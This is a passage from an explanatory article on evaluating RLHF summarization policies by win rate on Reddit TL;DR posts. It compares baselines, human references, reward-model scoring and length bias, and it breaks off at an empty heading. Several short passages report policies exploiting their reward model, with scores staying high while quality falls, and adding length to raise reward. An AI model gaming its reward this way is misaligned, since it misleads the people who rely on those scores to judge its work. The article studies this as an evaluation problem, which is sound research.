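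Suppose two teams start from Policy A in the invented example. One team makes it slightly better on the careful authors' posts. The other makes it much better on the careless authors' posts, which may be rambling and hard to summarize:

| Version of Policy A (invented) | Against careful authors | Against careless authors | Against all Reddit authors | Against a careful writer on every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
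| Slightly better on careful authors' posts | 56% | 90% | 66.2% | 54.2% |
| Much better on careless authors' posts | 50% | 99% | 64.7% | 62.5% |

The version with the small improvement leads by 1.5 points against the Reddit authors. If a careful writer had summarized every post, the other version would lead by more than 8 points, and it would also win 58% of direct comparisons with the first. Little of its improvement shows up against the Reddit authors because Policy A already beat the careless ones 90% of the time, so winning every one of those comparisons could add only 3 points to the overall win rate. Researchers can check for such a reversal by having people rate the references and then calculating separate win rates against the good and the poor ones.

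## Comparing against another model instead

Researchers can avoid carelessly written references by comparing the policy's summaries with another model's. What the win rate measures then depends on which model they pick.

### The SFT model

One option is to compare the policy against the SFT model it started from. If preference training changed nothing, the policy would score 50%, so a higher score measures what that training added. A score against the Reddit authors' TL;DRs reflects both this gain and how good the SFT model already was.

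In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used this comparison to test whether a language model could replace human preference labelers. Starting from one SFT model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, they trained an RLHF policy on human labels and an "RLAIF" policy on labels from a larger PaLM 2. Human evaluators preferred the RLHF policy to the SFT model 73% of the time and the RLAIF policy 71% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. Because both policies started from the same model, any difference between their win rates would mainly reflect the source of the labels.

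The same policies scored 80% and 79% against author references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the SFT model would itself beat the Reddit authors about 60% of the time. Other SFT models are weaker. Stiennon and colleagues' large one scored 43%, and one built on the small open model Pythia-2.8B scored 48.5% in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), with GPT-4 as judge. A policy that beats the authors on 61% of posts would therefore get very different results against the three:

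| SFT model | Win rate against author references | Implied win rate of the 61% policy over it |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues' large model | 43% | 67% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 48.5% | 62% |
| PaLM 2, small version | about 60% (calculated) | 51% |

The judges differed, so the last column is only a rough guide. But readers learn little from a win rate over an SFT model unless they know how good that model was, and scoring it against the author references takes just one more run.

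Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, report the comparison for two SFT models and two judges. Their method looks for the preference data that led a policy to write unsatisfactory outputs, makes the reward model unlearn those data, and then trains the policy further. They applied it to PPO and to ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm:

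| Policy | Pythia-2.8B, reward model as judge | Llama-2-7B, reward model as judge | Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 as judge | Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8% | 63.6% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| PPO with the new method | 76.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| ReMax | 62.7% | 69.6% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| ReMax with the new method | 75.6% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 78.1% |

The method helped in every case, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For PPO on Llama-2-7B, the gain is almost 12 points with the reward model as judge and 4 with GPT-4. The reward model is not an independent judge, because it was also used to select the unsatisfactory outputs that the method corrected. It is also unclear from the table whether PPO or ReMax is better, because their order changes with both the SFT model and the judge.

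Liu and colleagues used only a fifth of their 92,900 training examples for SFT, while Stiennon and colleagues trained their SFT models on about 117,000 TL;DRs. An SFT model trained on so few examples may be easier to beat.

The baseline can even change within one paper. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) compare policies trained on human labels with policies trained on a small language model's labels. They report "gold reward accuracy", which is a win rate over the SFT model with a reward model as judge. They train each SFT model on the outputs that the labels under test mark as chosen, so the policies start from different SFT models. If each policy is compared with its own SFT model, a method whose labels make that model worse has a weaker baseline to beat.

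### How many tries the gain is worth

A win rate over the SFT model corresponds to the number of summaries the SFT model would have to write for the best one to do as well as the policy's single summary.

Suppose that the SFT model writes N summaries of a post and the judge keeps its favorite. The SFT model then writes one more, which serves as the opponent. All N + 1 summaries come from the same model in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), and otherwise the judge's favorite wins:

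win rate of the best of N = N / (N + 1)

This is the limit mentioned earlier, 80% for the best of four. Solving for N gives the win rate divided by one minus the win rate, which is the odds of winning. Lee and colleagues' 73% is equivalent to the best of 2.7 tries. In Liu and colleagues' results, the PPO policies are equivalent to the best of 1.7 to 2.4 tries, and the policies with the new method to the best of 2.6 to 4.1. Someone who read four of the SFT model's summaries and kept the best would do about as well as the strongest policy in the table, which needs only one try.

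The formula is exact only if the judge ranks summaries consistently and also makes the selection. The opponent's summary must also be sampled at random from the SFT model in the same way as the others. If the model always writes its most likely summary instead, that summary may be better or worse than a typical sample.

In practice, a reward model usually selects the summary, and its rankings differ from the judge's. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, the best-of-N summaries scored 58.3% against author references and the SFT model scored 48.5%, which implies a win rate of about 60% over the SFT model. Even the best of two would reach 67% if the reward model ranked summaries as GPT-4 did. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also warns that with an imperfect reward model, a larger N can select outputs that score higher but are worse.

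Best-of-N selection is still a demanding standard for a training method. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other method that only samples from a model and evaluates the samples can do better on win rate. Rafailov and colleagues consider best-of-N impractical for everyday use because the model has to write N summaries for every post, but it is feasible as a baseline on a few hundred test posts.

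### The rival method

A researcher who wants to know whether DPO beats PPO can have the judge compare the two methods' summaries directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison when a new method has an obvious predecessor, but advise against using the result to draw conclusions about other pairs of methods.

Many papers report only win rates against author-written references, so it matters how well those predict a direct comparison between models. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policy won 61% of the time against the references, and their PPO policy won 57%. The odds are 1.56 and 1.33, and their ratio is 1.18, so DPO should win about 54% of direct comparisons with PPO. It actually won 54% when GPT-4 judged and 58% when people did.

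The agreement is encouraging but not a precise test. The DPO policy was sampled at temperature 0 for the 61% figure and at 0.25 for the direct comparison. The human figure comes from 272 responses, so its standard error is about 3 points and 58% is compatible with 54%. With a differently worded prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries only 47% of the time.

Two other papers allow the same check. Lee and colleagues also trained policies with a small language model as the source of feedback. In one version, "direct RLAIF", that model scored the summaries itself during training, and in the other it labeled pairs for a reward model. Xu and colleagues compared chatbots on general requests:

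| Comparison | Common opponent | Scores against it | Predicted | Direct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over PPO | Author references | 61% and 57% | 54% | 54% (GPT-4), 58% (people) |
| RLAIF over RLHF | SFT model | 71% and 73% | 48% | 50% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Author references | 79% and 80% | 48% | 50% |
| Direct RLAIF over RLAIF with a reward model | SFT model | 74% and 68% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo over Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4o | 50% and 32% | 68% | 72% |

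No prediction is off by more than 4 points. Where one system is clearly ahead, its lead tends to be somewhat larger in the direct comparison than in the prediction. Opponents of uneven quality would have this effect. In the invented example with careful and careless authors, the scores of 62% and 69.9% imply that Policy B beats Policy A on 59% of posts, when the true figure is 60%. That one-point gap is too small to explain an error of 4 points, but sampling error could account for much of the rest.

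A direct comparison can also mislead if it uses posts that helped improve one of the models. GPT-4 preferred Liu and colleagues' improved Llama-2-7B policy to plain PPO on 74.1% of 500 validation posts, but their method had used those same posts to find and correct unsatisfactory outputs, so the results favor the improved policy. On separate test posts, the two policies' scores against the SFT model imply a preference rate of only 55%.

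The treatment of close calls matters as well. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested one new method on Reddit posts against three opponents. They counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the summaries swapped places. In a second evaluation, people decided the cases that GPT-4 had left as ties. With each remaining tie as half a win, the results are:

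| Opponent of the new method | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with people deciding its ties |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 79% | 64.5% |
| PPO | 63.5% | about 64% |
| DPO | 59% | 61.5% |

By GPT-4's verdicts, PPO should beat the SFT model in about 68% of direct comparisons. With people deciding the ties, the two come out about equal. The change comes mostly from the comparison with the SFT model, where GPT-4 left 36% of posts as ties. People gave the SFT model 29 of those 36 points, left 7 as ties and gave the new method none. (The published shares for PPO in the second evaluation add up to 103%, so one of them must be wrong.)

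It also takes many posts to tell apart two models of similar quality. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* compares models on 50 randomly drawn posts and repeats this five times. The standard error over those 250 comparisons is about 3 points, so a win rate of 55% would not reliably show that one method is better. If the team that proposes a method also trains the model it is compared against, careless tuning of that model raises the new method's win rate without improving the method.

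### The chosen summary

Banerjee and colleagues used another existing baseline, the summary that labelers chose in each pair of the published comparison data. Using it takes no extra work, but its source and quality vary from post to post. It may be the Reddit author's TL;DR or the output of one of several models from 2020, and labelers may have chosen it over a good summary or a terrible one.

A chosen summary should be better than a typical one on average, because it has already won a comparison. If both summaries in a pair came from the same SFT model and the labeler ranked them as the judge would, the chosen summary would be the better of two samples. A new sample from the SFT model would then beat it only 33% of the time.

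*Cal-DPO* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, makes it possible to check this. It reports how eight training methods did on Reddit posts against both the SFT model and the chosen summaries, with Pythia-2.8B as the starting model and GPT-4 as judge:

| Method | Against the SFT model | Against chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 59.4% |
| CPO | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| DPOP | 73.0% | 58.8% |
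| IPO | 72.2% | 56.5% |
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% |
| DPO+NLL | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| SLiC | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| f-DPO | 66.2% | 51.4% |

Each row gives an estimate of how often the chosen summaries would beat the SFT model. DPO's odds of winning are 2.47 against the SFT model and 1.36 against the chosen summaries, so the chosen summaries should beat the SFT model with odds of 1.82, or 65% of the time. The eight estimates run from 63% to 68%, close to the 67% for the best of two. The match is partly luck, since the pairs did not come from this SFT model and labelers often disagree. According to Lee and colleagues, the agreement rate for these data is 73% to 77%. Still, f-DPO's 51.4% clearly doesn't mean that training achieved nothing.

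The two opponents produce nearly the same ranking. IPO and DPO swap places, as do DPO+NLL and SLiC, but the differences are about a point. Cal-DPO leads CPO, the next best method, by 2.5 points against the SFT model and by 0.5 against the chosen summaries. *Cal-DPO* also averages each method's two win rates. That average is the win rate against an opponent that uses the SFT model's summary half the time and the chosen one the other half, which is valid but hard to interpret.

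### One fixed model for everyone

Benchmarks for chatbots often compare every system with the same model. AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 general requests, uses GPT-4-Turbo. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test that uses an early version of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 350 requests and judges each pair of answers in both orders. A win earns 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss none. The average resembles a win rate multiplied by ten, except that clear wins and losses count three times.

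A team could have one model summarize the Reddit test posts once and publish the summaries. Other researchers would then compare against the same texts, as they do with author references, and the baseline summaries would vary less in quality. But the win rate would no longer measure how a policy compares with human-written summaries, and the choice of model would influence the ranking.

When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, two of these rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

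Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who found mid-strength opponents the most informative, also compared the opponent's influence with the judge's. They measured agreement with a human ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Replacing the best opponent with the worst lowered tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the best judge with the worst lowered it by 0.18 when every model was compared with every other. With their 22 models, a drop of 0.30 means that about 35 of the 231 pairs change order.

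A small trial can identify a poor opponent before the full test. With only 10 requests and at least 8 models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could estimate how often each opponent would separate two models, and the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results. They advise researchers to publish how often the opponent separates two models along with the ranking. An opponent is mid-strength relative to the systems under test, so a good opponent for today's policies may be too weak for later ones.

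They also had judges record whether a win was slight or clear. Using this information reduced the number of requests needed to detect a small difference from about 1,140 to 930.

### Ranking all systems together

A researcher can also avoid a fixed opponent by comparing every system with every other and fitting one Bradley–Terry strength to each. Five systems form ten pairs, so a test on 1,000 posts needs 10,000 comparisons, against 4,000 if one of the five serves as the opponent for the rest. With three systems, comparing all pairs takes three comparisons per post, the same number as comparing each system with an outside opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three systems and no natural opponent.

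The Reddit authors can be one of the entrants, with their strength set to zero so that each system's score shows how far it is above or below them. Lee and colleagues' win rates give scores of about 0.4 for their SFT model, 1.3 for the RLAIF policy and 1.4 for the RLHF policy. This scale keeps the comparison with human writing, while the differences between policies are estimated mostly from direct comparisons between them.

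A joint ranking can save human judges effort. Lee and colleagues' evaluators saw several summaries of a post at once and ranked them without ties. Ranking four summaries this way gives six pairwise comparisons, and the evaluator reads the post only once.

Larger tournaments become expensive when language models are the judges. Xu and colleagues reduce the cost by matching each new model mainly with others of similar strength. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 then takes about 5 pairings instead of about 20, with almost the same result.

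Joint ranking raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a large public vote only modestly, from 81.4% to 85.4%. Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised it to 95.0%, and the two changes together raised it to 96.4%. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, rankings based on a fixed opponent agreed with people, on average, about as well as the joint ranking once the test had around 600 requests. The ranking that used o3, the strongest model, as the opponent remained far behind.

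Some rankings use Elo ratings, a chess system based on the same formula but with ratings updated after every game. *am-ELO* (2025) points out that this makes language models' ratings unstable. The ratings depend on the order in which the software processes the comparisons, so researchers often shuffle the comparisons many times and average the resulting ratings. Fitting all the comparisons at once avoids the problem.

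No method of fitting can remove circular preferences. Suppose that a judge prefers whichever of two summaries is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a judge prefers model A's summaries to model B's for accuracy and coverage, B's to model C's for accuracy and brevity, and C's to A's for coverage and brevity. If B is the fixed opponent, A wins and C loses, so A looks better than C even though the judge prefers C when comparing the two directly. A joint ranking rates all three equally, which is fairer but doesn't show that every comparison had a clear winner.

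*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that human preferences contain such circles when some answers are better in one respect, such as brevity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a language model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent, and that circles appear when researchers pool its choices. Similarly, three labelers who each cared only about a different criterion in the table would produce the same circle by majority vote.

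How often circles occur depends on the judge and on how close the models are in quality. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o as judge, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found them about twice as often when the three models were close in quality as when they were far apart, and close models are already the hardest to rank.

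Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair in both orders, instead of in one random order, removed 17% to 44% of its circles. Among changes to the instructions, a checklist helped slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing ties made circles more common. *ELSPR* (2025) instead tries to remove inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges. If researchers publish the win rate for every pair along with the fitted strengths, readers can see where a single number per system fails to describe the results.

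## Better human summaries, and scores without an opponent

Researchers who still want to compare the policy with human writing can pay people to write better summaries, or group the Reddit authors' TL;DRs by quality and report a win rate for each group. They can also score each summary by itself, without an opponent.

### Whose summaries count as human

Papers do not always make clear who wrote their "human summaries". Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested a way to train a model on written criticism. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, summarized 100 Reddit posts. Two of the researchers commented on the summaries, and InstructGPT used each comment to write 20 revised versions. For each post, the team kept the version closest in meaning to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these 100 summaries.

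On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model won 51.0% of comparisons with the human summaries, with a standard error of 5 points. GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts won 44%, InstructGPT won 35%, and plain GPT-3 won 19%. The researchers concluded that their method had brought GPT-3 to "roughly human-level summarization ability".

The paper later explains that Reddit users wrote the human summaries for their own posts. The team neither rejected those TL;DRs nor commissioned replacements, so the writers had no instructions from researchers. In one post, a woman suspects that her boyfriend visited an old flame. Her TL;DR leaves out that he has lied to her before, but InstructGPT's improved version includes it. "Human-level" here means as good as Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, in the opinion of the one researcher who judged all these comparisons.

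### Paying people to write the references

The same team commissioned summaries for its next paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). The team selected 31 annotators from the data-labeling company Surge AI after checking their judgments and reading their trial summaries. For each post, an annotator compared two model summaries, criticized a third and then wrote an ideal one of at most 48 tokens. The instructions largely repeat Stiennon and colleagues' criteria, and add that the writer should not be able to find an obvious fault in the summary. Annotators took a little over three minutes on average to write a summary.

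Evaluators preferred the new summaries to the Reddit authors' TL;DRs 72.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Length may explain part of that lead, since the new summaries averaged 41.0 tokens and the TL;DRs averaged 32.5.

A preference of 72% means odds of about 2.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, dividing a policy's odds against the author references by 2.6 gives its odds against the commissioned summaries:

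| Win rate against author references | Expected win rate against commissioned summaries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 61% | 38% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 80% | 61% |

By this estimate, Stiennon and colleagues' 61% policy would lose most comparisons with people who spent three minutes on a summary, and their larger one, at 70%, would come close to a draw. The conversion is rough because the studies used different judges. The team's own two papers show how far off it can be:

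| System | Against Reddit authors, 2022 | Expected against commissioned summaries | Measured, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 improved summaries | 51% | 29% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 first drafts | 44% | 23% | 19.6% |
| InstructGPT | 35% | 17% | 22.5% |

Every score fell, as expected against stronger references, but InstructGPT also moved from last place to first. Stronger references alone are unlikely to explain that change in rank. Scheurer and colleagues list other changes, including comments from hired workers instead of the researchers, a different way of choosing the improved version, trained evaluators, and 698 test posts instead of 100.

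The best system in the 2023 paper also scored 51%, but against summaries by trained writers, where the earlier paper's 51% was against summaries by Reddit users. By the same conversion, the new score corresponds to about 73% against the Reddit users. The system was trained on 5,000 improved summaries, and a reward model picked the best of its 64 attempts at each test post.

Commissioned references do not make the judges more consistent. In two rounds of evaluation, people ranked the same summaries from two models alongside different competitors. The commissioned references also stayed the same, but one model's win rate against them rose from 31.3% to 36.0% and the other's from 28.9% to 35.4%.

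The paper also reports something close to the experiment that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford, training a model on good human summaries instead of Reddit authors' TL;DRs. GPT-3 fine-tuned on 5,000 commissioned summaries won 35.4% of comparisons with other commissioned summaries. In the same evaluation, InstructGPT won 45.1% when a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons chose the best of 64 attempts. Annotators took about a minute to make a comparison, less than a third of the time they took to write a summary. These results support the case for learning from preferences, but not conclusively, because InstructGPT began with more training and had 64 attempts at each post.

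### Hired writers in other fields

In news summarization, models clearly beat the standard references but only tied with better ones. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, first had crowd workers rate the references in two standard collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. XSUM takes the bold opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article. Workers found only 37% of the XSUM references faithful to the article, and most of the models scored higher.

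The team then hired six freelance writers and paid them $4 per article, each of which took 12 to 15 minutes to summarize. The writers had to produce about 50 words for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date, so unlike Reddit authors, they knew who the reader was. The team had OpenAI's Instruct Davinci model write summaries of the same average length.

| Writer | Rated faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
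|---|---|---|---|
| Published references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

In direct comparisons, annotators preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often. But they agreed with one another little more than expected by chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each annotator had consistent preferences, so the result depends heavily on which annotators are chosen. One who had also written summaries for the study, mostly in their own words, preferred the model's 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more from the article.

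*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that graduate students consistently preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human ones across five tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code, with 50 new items in each. However, the team built its human references in the same way as existing collections. For single news articles, it followed the CNN/DailyMail method, whose faults Stiennon and colleagues had already documented. The study is therefore good evidence that models beat references of this kind, but weak evidence about how they compare with people who set out to write a good summary.

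Later studies disagree about whether models have overtaken people:

- *References Matter* (2025) had three master's students rate summaries of 48 documents from varied genres. Four models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, typically scored higher than five human-written references.
- In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared an expert's summary with those of three models and put the expert's first 52% of the time. An even contest would have given 25%.
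- *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human references with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Annotators preferred the human summaries 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

The last study also commissioned new summaries that could not have been in the models' training data. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found models competitive because a single overall verdict combines fluency with informativeness, and models do better on fluency.

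Good human references can therefore still separate models from 2026. The models won between 10% and 34% of comparisons, which leaves plenty of room for higher or lower scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best of the five would beat the weakest about 82% of the time. It is uncertain whether the same holds for Reddit posts, since none of these later studies used them and a short personal story may be easier to summarize.

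Even a carefully written reference is only one of many good answers. In *Not too long do read* (2025), human summaries of a scientific paper matched other human summaries of it more closely than models' summaries did, but still scored only 0.27 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. Zhang and colleagues had three writers summarize every article, so the result depends less on one person's choices. Writing one summary for each of 500 Reddit posts would take about 27 hours at the pace of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators. Other teams can reuse the summaries if the researchers publish them, as Zhang's and Scheurer's teams did.

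### Sorting the Reddit authors' TL;DRs

A cheaper approach is to keep the Reddit authors' TL;DRs and rate their quality. Before anyone has seen the policy's summaries, raters score the TL;DR of every test post on a seven-point scale. The researchers also decide in advance how to group the scores, for example 1–3, 4–5 and 6–7. Other people then compare the policy's summaries with the TL;DRs as usual, and the researchers report the win rate and number of posts for each group. The average of the group win rates, weighted by the number of posts, must equal the overall win rate.

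In the invented example with 30% careless authors, this would show that Policy A's 62% combines a 50% win rate against careful authors with 90% against careless ones. Real raters make mistakes, though, and if they put a fifth of each kind of author in the wrong group, the measured win rates become 54% and 75%. The gap is still visible, but the policy now appears to beat the careful authors slightly.

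Grouping also makes the estimates less precise. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave 23% of the author references the top score, so a test on 1,000 posts would have about 230 in the top group. The win rate's standard error in that group would be about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the whole test. The groups may differ in other ways, since people who write careful TL;DRs may also write clearer posts, which are easier for the policy to summarize.

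Grouping posts by the results of the same comparisons used to calculate win rates skews those rates, as a chart in Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 paper shows. The researchers ranked five summaries of each post and grouped the posts by the rank of InstructGPT's first draft. The version improved with a comment beat the draft 83% of the time when the draft came fourth, but only 8% of the time when it came second. Much of this difference follows from the grouping. A second-place draft has lost to one of its four competitors, so they beat it 25% of the time on average, and a fourth-place draft has lost to three, which makes the average 75%. Feedback may also help most when the draft is bad, which is the paper's explanation.

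Sorting the TL;DRs with a reward model costs almost nothing but has a similar flaw. The scores reflect both a summary's quality and the reward model's errors, so many of the highest-scoring TL;DRs don't deserve their scores, and good TL;DRs that the reward model underrates end up in the lower groups. If the policy was trained on the same reward model, its summaries have the same undeserved advantages as the selected TL;DRs, and the test can no longer expose them. With human judges, the selected group will be easier to beat than a truly good one, but with a judge that shares the reward model's preferences, it will be harder.

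When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to TL;DRs from r/tifu, whose authors are not asking for advice, and the smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher 66% of the time. Sorting TL;DRs by the smaller model's scores would move ones with such questions up and concise ones down.

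### Rating each summary by itself

Raters can score a summary without comparing it to another, and their scores show in what respects one policy is better than another. Stiennon and colleagues' policies scored higher than the SFT models on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. All the models scored high on coherence, so their scores on that scale differed little. The team also used ratings when it tested its Reddit policies on news. Those policies wrote summaries only about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparisons hard to interpret.

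The main weakness of scoring summaries without an opponent is that people use scales differently, so one labeler's 5 may be another's 6. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons. If different people rate two policies, or the same people rate them months apart, the difference in scores may come from the raters. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing both policies' summaries in random order and adding a fixed set of older summaries to every batch. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar for their comparisons by including the SFT model's summaries against author references in most batches, so that a shift in those results would reveal a change in the labelers' standards. They found no shift beyond noise.

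A rating scale also has a maximum. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy already got the highest overall score for 45% of its summaries, so no later policy can score higher on those posts.

Language models can also rate summaries, but the scores may still depend on an opponent. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses GPT-4o to score summaries from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and coherence, using Scheurer and colleagues' Reddit data. The prompt contains two summaries and an instruction to compare them, so a mediocre summary may get a higher score next to a bad one. Researchers have to show the model one summary at a time to get independent scores.

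A narrower question can be easier to answer consistently. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators wrote down the most important fault in each InstructGPT draft, and other workers checked whether a new summary dealt with it. The commissioned summaries did so 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the best revisions InstructGPT made using the comment and 31% for revisions it made without it. The commissioned summaries had an advantage because the same person wrote both the criticism and the summary.

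### Checking the facts

A factual-consistency check looks only for errors such as invented details, which judges can miss in a fluent summary. One automatic method uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The score falls if the post does not support a statement in the summary. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers to score well on such a check, which requires no reference summary. They warn that the gain in consistency can make summaries less informative or lead the model to copy more of the source.

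A copied sentence about a side issue would pass the check perfectly. This is a serious limitation for Reddit posts, because most faults in their summaries are omissions. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators named missing information as the main fault of InstructGPT's summaries in 77% of cases and inaccuracy in only 16%.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example where the two standards conflict. In one Reddit post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. She fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law and offending her, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but it says that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. The other is accurate but omits most of the post, saying only that she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her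 mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second, though the second would always win on a factual check.

Such checks, like Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, also penalize authors for adding details they know but left out of the post. Pu and colleagues counted 62 unsupported sentences in the human summaries of groups of news articles and 5 in GPT-4's. Nearly three quarters of the human errors were information that was missing from the source but may be true.

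### A second reward model

Researchers can also score summaries with a reward model they didn't use to train the policy. This is often called a "gold" reward model because its scores stand in for human judgments. It is inexpensive to run, gives the same summary the same score every time, and can rate any number of policies. Afzali and colleagues used one to calculate win rates, but the average score can also be reported by itself.

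The scoring model must be separate from the one the policy trains on, because the policy can learn to exploit that one. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to different degrees against a reward model, people at first liked the summaries better. With more training, quality fell while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

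A different reward model may still make the same errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained two reward models on the same human comparisons. On pairs of summaries from the larger preference-trained policy, the models agreed with each other 71% of the time but with labelers only 57% and 62% of the time. Some of that gap comes from disagreement among the labelers, who agreed with one another on only about 60% of these pairs. The rest may come from errors that the two models share. If so, a policy that exploits one model would also score well on the other.

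New training data reduces this risk but changes whose preferences the score represents. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons made by their own annotators. It predicted those annotators' choices 73% of the time, but predicted the choices of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers only 62% of the time. The same kind of model trained on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' labelers predicted both groups' choices 69% of the time. Which of two policies a gold model scores higher can therefore depend on whose comparisons it was trained on.

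*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) shows one way to check such a model, though not on summaries. The researchers used a separate preference model, meant to serve as the standard, to pick the best of 16 responses, and a Claude model compared each pick with a random one of the 16. The picks won 83% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another. On the second dataset, picks by one of the models under test won 67% of the time, so the standard was not the most accurate model available.

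For summaries, the most relevant check on a reward model is how often it agrees with human comparisons of the policies being tested. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs from the SFT model of the same size, but on only 62% of pairs from the preference-trained policy. The Reddit authors' TL;DRs average zero on the reward model's scale, so a policy's average score still measures its distance from them, although the difference between two policies' scores would be the same with any other zero point.

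## Controlling for summary length

A longer summary can cover more of the post, and judges reward coverage. The Reddit authors' TL;DRs in the usual test set are 24 to 48 tokens long, and policies trained on preferences tend toward the upper limit. Stiennon and colleagues' policies improved most on coverage, which extra length would also improve. A policy may therefore beat the Reddit author because it chose its material better, or only because it wrote more.

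### Why trained policies write more

Labelers only mildly prefer longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues' labelers compared two summaries by the same model, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the summaries labelers preferred averaged 37.9 tokens and the ones they rejected averaged 35.2.

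Training can amplify labelers' preference for longer summaries. On pairs of summaries from the SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters, labelers chose the longer one 57% of the time, while the reward model of the same size scored it higher 60% of the time. PPO then trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, and adding length is an easy way to do that.

DPO can lengthen summaries much more. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on the same comparisons, and its summaries were about twice as long on average as those in the training data. In DPO, the policy's probabilities imply a reward for every text. This implied reward had little or no relation to length on the training examples, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own outputs. The length preference thus appeared mainly on texts unlike those people had compared.

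SFT models, by contrast, tend to favor shorter summaries. In Stiennon and colleagues' pairs, an SFT model assigned the higher probability to the longer summary only 26% to 30% of the time, because every added token multiplies the probability by another number below one. A model that always picks the most likely next token may therefore write shorter summaries than the authors it imitates. In that case, a policy's summaries would differ more in length from the SFT model's than either would from the references.

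### Estimating the win rate at equal length

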